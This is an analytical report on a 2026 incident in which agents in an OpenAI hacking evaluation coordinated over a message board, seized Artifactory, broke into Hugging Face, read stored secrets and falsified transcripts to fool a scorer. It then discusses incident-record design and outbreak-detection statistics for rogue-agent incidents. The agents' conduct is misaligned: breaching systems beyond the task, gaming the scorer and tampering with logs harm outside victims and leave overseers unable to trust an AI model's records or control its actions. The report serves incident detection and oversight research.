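On June 26 agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced the sweep to the ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to post messages to one another and to get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

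OpenAI has not given their reasons, but the test offered an innocent explanation. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so a responder would expect agents to probe whatever they can reach. This is an unusually clear case of masking, because the developer had asked for behavior that closely resembled the threat. The explanation fits the message board much less well, since OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation.

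Two further facts would probably have changed the advice. The agents already had administrator control, but by OpenAI's account responders found evidence of this only on July 5. Another team had also seen agents using a message board a month earlier, and knowing that would have made the second board hard to dismiss as a quirk of a single run.

### July 4 to 7: OpenAI repairs the flaw and resumes testing

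The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. The next day, responders found an unauthorized account and software that agents had installed, which meant that agents had taken control of the whole service. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked the login that agents had shared, blocked the flaw and, on July 6, reported it to the company that makes Artifactory. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

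The responders seem to have understood the problem as a security flaw that an agent had found, and they closed it competently. But the evidence was fragmented even within a single company. Responders had identified the message board on June 27, yet according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realize at the time that the board existed or that communication among the agents mattered.

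The repair did not change the models' tendency to look for another hole. Agents tried and failed to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service on July 6, then succeeded just after midnight UTC on July 8. Anyone comparing the three episodes would have seen agents reach the internet in May, probe the network together in June and take over a service by July. That sequence was a good reason to run a handful of agents on the repaired service and watch them closely before launching tens of thousands.

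### July 8 to 13: the intrusion

The agents set up a new message board on July 8. On July 10 one of them found 14 working Hugging Face logins that their owners had exposed online. Early on July 11 agents extracted internal data from Hugging Face, and that afternoon they began running their own commands on its servers. By July 13 they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

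OpenAI's chronology lists no alert from its own systems during these days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that the company's monitoring was inadequate and had failed to alert the researchers running the test. That criticism is fair for the week of the intrusion, but the monitoring did produce alerts in June and early July. People investigated those alerts but underestimated what they had found.

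### July 16 to 20: from customer to culprit

On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an "autonomous AI agent system" had broken in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

Any customer would have asked this, and nothing in the announcement pointed to OpenAI. But OpenAI seems to have considered only whether it was a victim, even though it was running a very large number of agents on hacking exercises that week and had found twelve days earlier that such agents had taken over one of its own services. It could have searched its network records for traffic to Hugging Face, or asked Hugging Face which servers the attack had come from. By July 20, Hugging Face had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its investigation.

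The alert that led responders to ExploitGym came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's access permissions. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these included credentials for the tool that had raised the alert.

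At first the incident looked like another internal compromise, like the one on July 5. Then, on July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own break-in, and its investigators had also found the same storage account. These matches left little doubt that the two companies were chasing the same intruders. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

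OpenAI was partly lucky to learn of the agents' role when it did. The activity behind the July 19 alert was an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure and played no part in the Hugging Face compromise. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have learned of their role only when Hugging Face traced the server name.

### How much of this is hindsight?

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some signals could have led to an earlier response. But as with Pearl Harbor, a fair judgment of the company also depends on how many other alerts its staff handled in the same weeks, and how many of those looked just as bad but came to nothing.

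OpenAI has not published how many alerts from hacking tests responders examined, and METR's assignment did not cover how the company detects or investigates incidents. The number affects whether a rule of stopping the test at every alert would have been practical. Suppose, with invented figures, that responders examined 10 such alerts in the 50 days after the May 26 escape, and that 3 of them belonged to this series. The rule would have caused 7 needless interruptions. If they had examined 600 alerts, including the same 3, it would have caused 597, or about 12 a day, and people would soon have abandoned it.

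OpenAI's staff may have had a lot to deal with. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the company's training procedures told Reuters that it often runs many evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. Reuters also described red flags, including models that had reportedly shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests. These reports make the responders' decisions more understandable, but they reflect less well on the people who decided how many tests to run and how many staff would watch them.

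A heavy workload doesn't explain the responders' advice on June 27, however. They had time to investigate and found the message board, but still advised against stopping. They apparently had no rule that treated agents communicating across separate runs as serious in itself. OpenAI is now writing a rule that makes unauthorized coordination among agents a trigger for escalation. Under its new procedure, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

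OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the system works, because OpenAI checked it against a case whose outcome it already knew. OpenAI has not published how often the system raises false alarms. An alert also does not guarantee that anyone will decide to stop the agents.

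A simple count of incidents could also have misled analysts. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model behind the intrusion and found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication among agents had stayed roughly constant, while the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. An analyst who tracked only the total would have seen a steady background level of activity.

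Months before the intrusion, two OpenAI employees emailed executives a broader warning that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and they added no safeguards, according to a New York Times investigation that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The Times had seen the messages, but the claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes security concerns seriously.

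The emails amounted to strategic warning, since they identified the weakness early enough for executives to fix it. They may have stood out less at the time than they do in hindsight, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other emails raising concerns its executives received.

### How the agents worked together

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from July 7. According to METR, about 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and 13 and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began quickly joined in.

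The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newer agent, which had the same exercise and a much larger computing budget. The successor sent out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced back to the successor. Agents also developed conventions for claiming a job, putting it on hold and vetoing another agent's plan, although these didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

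Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to try experiments that could end their runs. One recruit hesitated because it still had budget left, then reasoned that the results would be worth more to the others than its own slim chance of passing. METR could not confirm that the recruit ran the experiment.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject improperly obtained answers. They spent most of their effort on fooling this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. METR believes OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could simply have submitted their answers.

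### Why this counts as local coordination

The agents shared the aim of passing a test, which makes this local coordination. The best evidence of that aim is their reasoning, which OpenAI let METR read. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. Neither report describes an agent trying to keep itself running after its task had ended, and some agents knowingly risked ending their own runs early. When Hugging Face revoked their access, several agents only noted this and waited.

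Activity in the attack dropped after the agents failed to find anything useful about the scorer, which is some evidence that they wanted nothing else. That evidence is weaker because a large share of the agents, including every leading coordinator of the attack that METR identified, also stopped running at about the same moment early on July 12. METR doesn't know why they stopped but suspects that some outside process ended them.

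Other findings suggest the case may have been more than a routine incident. The same analysis found that 66 of the 100 agents had a broader interest in acquiring infrastructure or credentials that the group could share, though METR did not check these classifications in detail. The agents also treated the message board as an authority. One asked the board for permission to email a researcher and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, but METR found only three to six that considered telling a human what was going on, and none did.

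The most troubling evidence is that on July 19, after the attack, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of Artifactory. This comes closer to strategic coordination because the access outlasted the group that obtained it, although there is no sign that the earlier agents were planning for successors on another model. A series of groups with narrow aims could accumulate dangerous access without any of them intending to.

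Local coordination is still the better description, because the agents' aim is well documented and their lasting access looks like a by-product. That judgment covers only what the agents did in July. METR did not examine whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

The agents also behaved alike partly because about 95 percent of those involved were copies of one research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. At least two agents appear to have independently invented personal mailboxes on the board, a few hours apart. Without access to the messages and the agents' reasoning, an outsider would have struggled to tell which actions came from instructions and which came from the agents' similarity.

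### Records that the agents had partly falsified

METR's findings have limits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could redact anything that was not public. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. It acknowledges that some of its drafting and redaction decisions reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators.

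The visits produced quite different findings. By the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which recorded what each agent reasoned and did, but these turned out to contain only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. On the third visit, they had about 1,300 transcripts, which covered over 90 percent. They learned only then that agents had falsified some of the transcripts.

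At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contain places where the recorded action differs from the one the agent took. All the cases METR noticed were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer. METR found no sign that the agents had succeeded in rewriting older entries. But the true number of affected transcripts is probably somewhat higher, and more skillful falsification would have been harder to notice. There was also so much material that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the intrusion. The investigators caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

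OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, whereas METR found altered entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements could be true if the monitors read a different record from the one METR received, but neither organization explains the difference.

Even a little falsification makes a clean record less reassuring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a transcript looks clean 95 percent of the time when an agent has behaved and 10 percent of the time when it hasn't. A clean transcript is then 9.5 times more likely if the agent behaved. If agents can disguise half of the transcripts that would have revealed misbehavior, 55 percent of misbehaving agents will have clean transcripts, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. A clean transcript is then only weak evidence that an agent behaved, even though most of its entries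 are still true.

Investigators can get around this by relying on records that the agents could not alter. It helped METR that the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning and often discussed the tampering openly in it, but it would be unwise to count on that in future. Some of the evidence that settled who had attacked Hugging Face came from outside OpenAI, including the credentials Hugging Face had already replaced and the server name its own investigators had found.

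## Building a record of incidents that can be compared

Matching records from two companies left little doubt about who had attacked Hugging Face. To link other incidents, analysts need similar matches across dozens of accounts from organizations that disagree about what is worth reporting. Before comparing these incidents, analysts have to decide what counts as an incident and record each one in the same form.

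### What counts as a control incident

In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The document, dated October 16, lists ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test advanced agents and defines an "SI control incident". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

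A control incident is, in effect, an incident caused by a rogue agent. The agencies describe it as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise an operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures.

The definition doesn't require harm, an outside victim or even a computer break-in. An agent that makes a payment or moves machinery without permission could cause a control incident. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

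Actions that result from prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads) count as instructed, and so do those of a deliberately backdoored model. Analysts need to separate instructed from uninstructed actions because prompt injection points to a human attacker. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects to excluding instructed actions, since the victim suffers an intrusion either way. He is right that the distinction doesn't matter for the victim's immediate response. Analysts often won't know whether an agent was instructed when they first record an incident, so the record needs a third option for incidents whose cause is still unknown.

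### Two borderline cases

The first is AISI's hacking exercises, in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* notes that no agent escaped a sandbox and that AISI had deliberately switched on internet access. A record limited to escapes would therefore omit all 10 runs. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, separates incidents, which involve actual harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to it. AISI's investigators found no resulting harm, so the case would probably be a hazard.

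The AISI case counts under the American definition only because of the word "implicit". AISI had not explicitly told its agents what not to do online, though no reasonable operator would want them to invent identities and press a stranger into accepting malicious code. Analysts then have to decide what to count, because the same case could be recorded as one report, 10 runs or 19 actions.

The second case is the note that an OpenAI agent left on Artifactory on May 12, asking other agents to upload a file it lacked. The note harmed nobody and stayed inside the company. Whether it was a control incident depends on whether one message is "significant", a word the agencies don't define. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter idea of loss of control, which requires human oversight to fail in a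 way that leads to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The note clearly doesn't meet that standard.

Yet the note was an early sign of the behavior that ended in the Hugging Face intrusion, and a record limited to serious harm would have left it out. But if the definition were loose enough to count every unauthorized message as an incident, the more than 70,000 messages and files that agents exchanged in July would outnumber everything else in the record.

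The best solution is probably to record a wide range of incidents and apply a narrower definition when counting them. Each entry would record separately whether the action caused harm, left a contained environment, broke an explicit rule or followed somebody's instructions. It would also include a number linking it to any larger event it was part of. Analysts could then count runs, actions or whole events, and recount them if the definition changed.

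Broad categories need the same care because they can group different kinds of incidents together. Slides that NIST presented in May proposed one class for attacks on AI systems and another for "misuse or malfunction". The second class would include both a swarm of agents directed by a criminal and a swarm that exceeds its task without human direction.

### What to record, and who can see it

The fields below cover what analysts need to test the five explanations for a cluster. The last column lists who can usually supply the information, though this varies with where the agent runs.

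| Field | What it is for | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of action, discovery and disclosure | Ordering events and measuring delays | Developer or evaluator; victim, if its logs survive |
| Exact model and version | Checking for a common cause | Developer and evaluator; a user may know only the product's name |
| Assigned task and tools | Checking whether anyone instructed the action | User or evaluator; developer, if it keeps the transcript |
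| Boundary crossed | Applying different definitions | Whoever set the boundary |
| Target and effect | Finding repeated targets and judging harm | Victim |
| Infrastructure, such as servers, accounts and addresses | Linking incidents that look unrelated | Cloud provider; victim, in part |
| Contact with other agents | Checking for coordination | Developer, or whoever hosts the channel they used |
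| Who detected it, and how | Allowing for uneven search effort | Whoever files the report |

No single party can complete the record. The TechRadar column notes that developers can see what their agents wrote and which tools they called, but only the organization receiving those calls can see what they did. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in security, investigations and AI safety about detecting AI systems outside human control. They concluded that much of the most telling evidence is proprietary, and that the cloud and model providers who hold it are not the organizations watching for this risk. Outsiders can see even less when an agent runs entirely on its owner's machine.

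Public accounts of Claude's false homicide tip supply the dates, model, task and target for such a record. The boundary is harder to state, because Anthropic had told the model to carry out tasks but not to give the police false information. The remaining entries are the infrastructure and any contact with other agents. If nobody has established these, the record should say "unknown" rather than "none", because "none" would treat missing evidence as evidence that the agent worked alone.

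The boundary field should also distinguish an agent that lacked permission from one that misused permission it had. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud division, assigned a routine bug fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. If the agent's account allowed the deletion, nothing in the access logs would look irregular, and reviewers would have to compare the deletion with the assigned task to see a problem.

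Existing forms cover some of these fields. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026) requires an incident register to record when the incident occurred and was discovered, a description, the actions taken in response and the recipients of any report. An analyst could use the dates to calculate how long discovery took, but would have to search the free-text description for everything else. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes a fuller record for agents that covers the assignment, what the agent did beyond it, the evidence, the containment and the effect on third parties. It sensibly separates what the agent did from what researchers believe it intended. But it omits the model's version and contact with other agents, which an analyst needs to tell a common cause from coordination.

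CISA updated its general form for reporting cyber incidents on November 9. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, the form now uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for attackers' tactics and techniques, to help the agency connect seemingly unrelated incidents. This should help with agents that break into systems, but less with incidents such as a false police tip. A shared technique also doesn't show whether a person was in charge. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop in May also asked for common reporting formats and consistent terms.

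Severity scores will be hard to compare for some time. Under the October practices, each organization should set its own scoring, and a shared system is left to future work. Until one exists, it will be more useful to record the facts behind a score, such as how many outside systems an agent reached, than the score itself.

All of this depends on evidence surviving. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarizes the later practices, which call for time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that are detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions and reasoning, and for giving timelines and transcripts to the affected parties. The altered transcripts at OpenAI show that tamper resistance is necessary. The victim's own logs are also a useful check because the agent usually doesn't control them.

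### The records that already exist

Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that, as of October 30, the ledger held 59 incidents that took place between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an incident's first action to its disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 percent of the incidents had a fully disclosed root cause, and 12 percent had the exact model and version identified.

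Only 7 of the 59 incidents (12 percent) have entries that name the exact model and version, which severely limits the search for common causes. The 59 incidents form 1,711 possible pairs, and both entries name the exact model and version in only 21 of them, or about 1 percent. For the rest, nobody relying on the public disclosures can check whether the same version was behind both incidents.

Manifold's count comes from a vendor that benefits if customers think the problem is large. Its scope is also broader than the American definition in some ways and narrower in others. Requiring harmful action would exclude the note on Artifactory, while actions an operator "did not intend" could include those an outside attacker caused by prompt injection.

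Paolo Passeri, who runs the security site Hackmageddon, launched a live timeline called *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) on October 8. It covers reported cases in which agents escaped a sandbox, exceeded their mandate or acted without authorization, and readers can download the data and do their own count. An event involving two companies counts once for each, as does an event involving several techniques, so adding up the company or technique counts would overstate the number of events. The timeline also lists agents under standard model or product names, which makes charting easier but may hide the version. Because the total changes as Passeri adds events, anyone quoting it should give the date.

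Both lists depend largely on what companies and journalists choose to publish. The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, instead collects conversations with AI systems that users have shared publicly and searches them for scheming, deception and other worrying behavior. Bollinger and colleagues credit it with documenting hundreds of real-world incidents and consider this method one of the three most promising ways to detect loss of control from outside. Their expert adviser works at the Centre, so their endorsement is not fully independent.

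The same paper, published in June before the Hugging Face intrusion, stated that no real-world loss of control had been confirmed. The Observatory's count of hundreds is compatible with that statement because it covers worrying behavior, not just AI systems that have escaped human control. The Observatory's material probably overrepresents conversations that people found striking enough to post, and it would miss an agent working on a server with no user watching. Still, it can capture behavior that a developer never noticed or chose not to disclose.

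The AI Incident Database is broader, collecting reports of harm from many kinds of AI systems. Bollinger and colleagues rate such databases as easy to monitor but only moderately useful for detecting loss of control. An analyst would first have to separate reports of agents that exceeded their instructions from reports of chatbots that gave bad advice and people who used AI to commit fraud.

Scope alone can make one list longer than another. PointGuard AI (2026), another security vendor, announced on February 18 that it had documented nearly 80 significant incidents since the start of 2025. That is more than Manifold's total eight months later, mainly because PointGuard's tracker also covers software vulnerabilities, data leaks and attacks on AI systems. The announcement placed more than half of its incidents in "the first 90 days of 2026", but it was published on the 49th day of the year.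 Vendors' counts are useful, but an analyst should recount the underlying entries before inferring a trend.

### Why the latest month always looks quiet

If every incident eventually becomes public and the delays follow an exponential distribution with Manifold's median of 70 days, half of the incidents still hidden at any moment would come out within the next 70 days. The chance that an incident from t days ago is public today would be 1 − 2^(−t/70), which is about 13 percent after two weeks and 24 percent after four.

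If incidents were spread evenly over the past 28 days, the share now public is the average of that formula over the period:

1 − (1 − 2^(−28/70)) / ((28/70) × ln 2) ≈ 0.127

Only about 13 percent of the latest month's incidents would be public, and about 87 percent would still be hidden.

This can make a steady rate look like a steep decline. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 incidents occur in every 28-day period. An analyst who counts public incidents today would find about 12 from the fourth most recent period, 10 from the third, 7 from the second, and 3 from the latest. If incidents had instead doubled to 40 in the latest period, about 5 of them would be public, and the analyst would still see a decline from the previous period's 7.

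Dividing the latest count by 0.127 corrects for this on average, but the estimate is very unstable when the count is small. One public incident would imply 8 in total, and five would imply 39. A safer method is to save a dated copy of the record every month and compare periods at the same age, such as what was public about October at the end of October with what was public about September at the end of September. This works only if the speed of disclosure stays roughly constant, and it still covers only a small fraction of recent incidents.

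### Why 70 days is probably too short

Manifold could measure how long a company took to disclose an incident only after the company had disclosed it. Its October ledger would therefore include a September incident disclosed after three weeks but miss one disclosed the following March. Statisticians call this right truncation, and it makes delays look shorter than they are.

The effect could be large. Suppose that incidents occurred at a constant rate from July 2025 through September 2026 and that the true median delay was 100 days, again with an exponential distribution. About a quarter of the incidents would still have been hidden on October 30, and the median delay among the disclosed ones would have been about 70 days, the figure Manifold found. Only about 9 percent of incidents from the past 28 days would be public, instead of 13 percent. If incidents became more common during 2026,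 the true median would have to be more than 100 days to produce Manifold's figure, because more incidents would be too recent to have been disclosed.

These calculations are only a guide, since companies often disclose in batches and real delays don't follow a neat curve. Anthropic's July search found incidents from several dates, and it published three of them together. These would look like a sudden cluster at the end of July if counted by publication date, so analysts should place incidents on a timeline by date of action and use the disclosure date only to study delays.

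Long delays can also mean that evidence is lost, because organizations typically keep logs for 90 days, according to the TechRadar column. The column cites 72 days before Anthropic discovered the homicide tip, 84 days before OpenAI notified Australia of a breach and roughly four months before Google confirmed that its Gemini model had breached three companies. With a median delay of 70 days, about 41 percent of disclosures would come after the 90-day mark. Some victims hear privately before the public does, but those who don't could no longer check the developer's account against their own records.

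### Duplicates and uneven attention

A record can count the same incident twice when the companies involved describe it separately. A careless compiler could have listed Hugging Face's announcement in July and OpenAI's disclosure five days later as two incidents, an attack by unknown agents on one company and a sandbox escape at the other. Trackers also borrow from one another. PointGuard names the AI Incident Database among its sources, so an incident that appears in both may not have been confirmed independently.

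Duplicates are particularly harmful in a search for coordination because two entries for one event will share a date, a target and a technique, which is the pattern an analyst looks for in a coordinated campaign. Analysts should remove duplicates before testing for links. But merging entries for separate incidents would hide real coordination, so analysts should keep the original reports attached to each combined entry in case they need to split it again.

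Attention also affects how many incidents become known. The Hugging Face intrusion gave journalists a reason to cover minor cases and developers a reason to search old logs. This must explain some of the rise in known incidents after July, since Anthropic found incidents that had happened months earlier. Coverage also favors famous companies. The TechRadar column attributes roughly 30 disclosed accounts between July and October to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its author thinks the true number is probably over 80, based on his own tally, but doesn't explain how he counted.

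Analysts can partly correct for differences in attention by recording how much material each search covered. Searching twice as many runs under the same conditions should find roughly twice as many incidents, which would look like a worsening problem if the number of runs weren't recorded. Rates can still differ for reasons other than how dangerous the agents are. Anthropic's first three incidents involved about 1 in 23,500 of the runs it searched, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 1 run in 12, but the test conditions differed and Anthropic was looking for runs that had reached real systems by mistake.

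Some incidents never become public. Analysts can estimate part of their number by comparing two independently compiled lists. In an invented example, developers report 40 incidents, victims report 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The developers' list therefore includes two thirds of the incidents victims reported. If it also includes two thirds of all incidents, there were 60 in total, of which 50 are known and 10 are on neither list.

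The method fails if both lists draw on the same news stories, as two press-based trackers would. The lists will overlap heavily, and the method will underestimate how many incidents are missing. Developers' transcripts and victims' logs are a better pair, but they are not fully independent either, because both sides are more likely to notice a conspicuous break-in. A discreet agent is likely to be missing from both lists, and the estimate will tend to leave it out too.

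## Setting a baseline and detecting an excess

Once incidents are recorded in the same form, an analyst can count them each week and check whether the latest count is higher than usual. Public health agencies do this for thousands of infectious organisms. Salmonella makes some people ill every week, so a single case means little, but an unusual number of cases may point to contaminated food. The agencies compare each count with a baseline, the number and kind of cases they would expect if nothing new were happening. Statistical methods called aberration detection raise an alert when a count exceeds the baseline by more than chance would explain.

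Analysts could apply the same methods to rogue-agent incidents. The incident counts in the examples below are invented and treated as already adjusted for late disclosures.

### Comparing a count with the previous seven

The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) suits situations where little past data exists. Its simplest rule, C1, uses only the seven counts before the latest one:

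C1 = (latest count − mean of the previous 7) / (standard deviation of the previous 7)

The standard deviation measures how widely the counts vary around their mean. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* (Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues, 2019) tested a version of C1 that raises an alert when its statistic exceeds 3.

Suppose the incident counts for seven weeks are 9, 12, 10, 13, 11, 8 and 14. The mean is 11. The squared differences from the mean add up to 28, and dividing by 6 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 2.16. Three standard deviations above the mean is 17.5, so a weekly count of 18 or more would trigger an alert.

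Seven counts give only a rough idea of the normal variation. If incidents happened independently at a constant average rate, the weekly counts would follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. With a mean of 11, the standard deviation would be 3.3, and chance alone would produce 18 or more incidents in about 3 percent of weeks. An analyst who relied on the textbook probability of exceeding three standard deviations, about 0.1 percent, would expect a false alarm every 14 years but get one about every seven months.

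Very low counts cause a different problem. If each of the seven weeks had exactly one incident, the standard deviation would be zero, and two incidents in the following week would trigger an alert. In *Evaluating and implementing temporal, spatial, and spatio-temporal methods for outbreak detection*, Mathes and colleagues (2017) dealt with this in New York City's data by setting a minimum standard deviation of 1.

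A large outbreak can also make the rule miss the next one. If the eighth week of the example had 30 incidents, C1 would raise an alert, but the 30 would then enter the baseline and lift the following week's limit from 18 to 36, so a second week of 30 would not trigger an alert. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) shows this happening after a German salmonella outbreak in 2011.

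EARS has two variants that partly address these weaknesses. C2 works like C1 but leaves a gap of two periods between the baseline and the latest count, so that the start of an outbreak doesn't immediately raise the limit. C3 combines the three latest values of C2 and raises an alert when the result exceeds 2:

C3 = sum of max(0, C2 − 1) over the latest three periods

### Adding up small excesses

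A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is designed to catch a rise that is too small to stand out in any one week. The analyst chooses an expected count m, an allowance k and a limit h, and updates a running total S each week:

S = max(0, previous S + latest count − m − k)

The total S grows when a count exceeds m + k and shrinks when a count is below m + k, but it never drops below zero. The analyst raises an alarm when S passes h. The allowance k is usually half the increase that the analyst wants to detect, so an allowance of 1.5 suits an increase of 3 incidents a week.

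Suppose the next five weeks bring 13, 14, 15, 15 and 16 incidents, all below 18. With m fixed at 11, an allowance of 1.5, a limit of 10 and a starting total of zero, the CUSUM reaches 10.5 in the fifth week and raises an alarm. The last column of the table shows what happens if the analyst instead resets m each week to the mean of the previous seven weeks.

| Week | Incidents | Count needed for a C1 alert | CUSUM, m fixed at 11 | CUSUM, moving m |
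|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 | 18 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 14 | 18 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 15 | 19 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 11 | 15 | 20 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 16 | 21 | 10.5 | 5.6 |

Salmon and colleagues describe a more general CUSUM that sums the logarithms of weekly likelihood ratios, which compare a raised rate with an unchanged one. In the example, if counts follow a Poisson distribution, no single week's count is more than 2.4 times as probable under a mean of 14 as under a mean of 11, but the five weeks' counts together are about 13.5 times as probable.

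The result depends heavily on the size of the increase the test is set to detect. A likelihood-ratio CUSUM set to detect a doubling, from 11 to 22, would barely rise over these five weeks, because any weekly count below 16 is evidence against a doubling. More sensitive settings produce more false alarms. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 11, the CUSUM in the table would raise a false alarm about once every year or two.

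### How a moving baseline hides gradual escalation

The table also shows the main danger of a baseline that updates itself, which is that it rises with the number of incidents and can hide the increase. The count needed for a C1 alert rises from 18 to 21 and stays above the actual count. The CUSUM with the moving mean reaches only 5.6. If incidents then stayed at 16 a week, it would peak at about 6.6 and start to fall, because the mean would have adjusted to the higher level.

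C3 does better here, reaching 2.3 in the twelfth week and raising an alert at the same time as the CUSUM with the fixed mean. But if the count stayed at 16, C3 would drop back below its limit a week later, and anyone who had hesitated over the alert would see it disappear while the problem continued.

A fixed baseline avoids this, but it goes out of date. If agents become more common for harmless reasons, a CUSUM with a mean fixed in the spring will raise an alarm by autumn and keep doing so. A reasonable compromise is to run a fixed and a moving baseline together, and change the fixed one only at set dates and for a recorded reason. Someone then has to decide that 16 incidents a week are acceptable, whereas a moving average would rise to that level automatically.

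### Using earlier years to predict this week

Many European public health agencies use a regression method that the statistician Paddy Farrington and colleagues published in 1996. It estimates an expected count μ for each week and allows the counts to vary more than a Poisson distribution would:

log μ = a + b × week

variance of the count = φ × μ

The number φ measures overdispersion. It is 1 for Poisson counts and higher for more erratic ones. The original method works as follows:

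1. Collect the counts for the same week in each of the past five years, along with the three weeks on either side. This gives 35 counts and allows for the seasons.
2. Fit the model to them, keeping the trend b only if the evidence for one is strong enough.
3. Give unusually high past counts less weight and fit the model again, so that old outbreaks don't inflate the baseline.
4. Predict μ for the current week and set an upper limit U = μ + z × √(φμ + the variance of the estimate of μ). The multiplier z depends on how many false alarms the agency will accept and is 2.58 for 0.5 percent of weeks.
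5. Raise an alert if the count exceeds U.

Agencies that monitor many organisms also rank the alerts by an exceedance score, (count − μ) / (U − μ), so that staff can start with the most extreme.

*An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems* (Noufaily, Enki and colleagues, 2012) revises the method because it produced too many false alarms. The revised version uses every week of the past five years except the latest 26, so that an outbreak already under way can't raise its own baseline. It includes a separate term for each part of the year and reduces the weight of only the most extreme past counts. It takes U from a negative binomial distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the bell curve behind the original formula.

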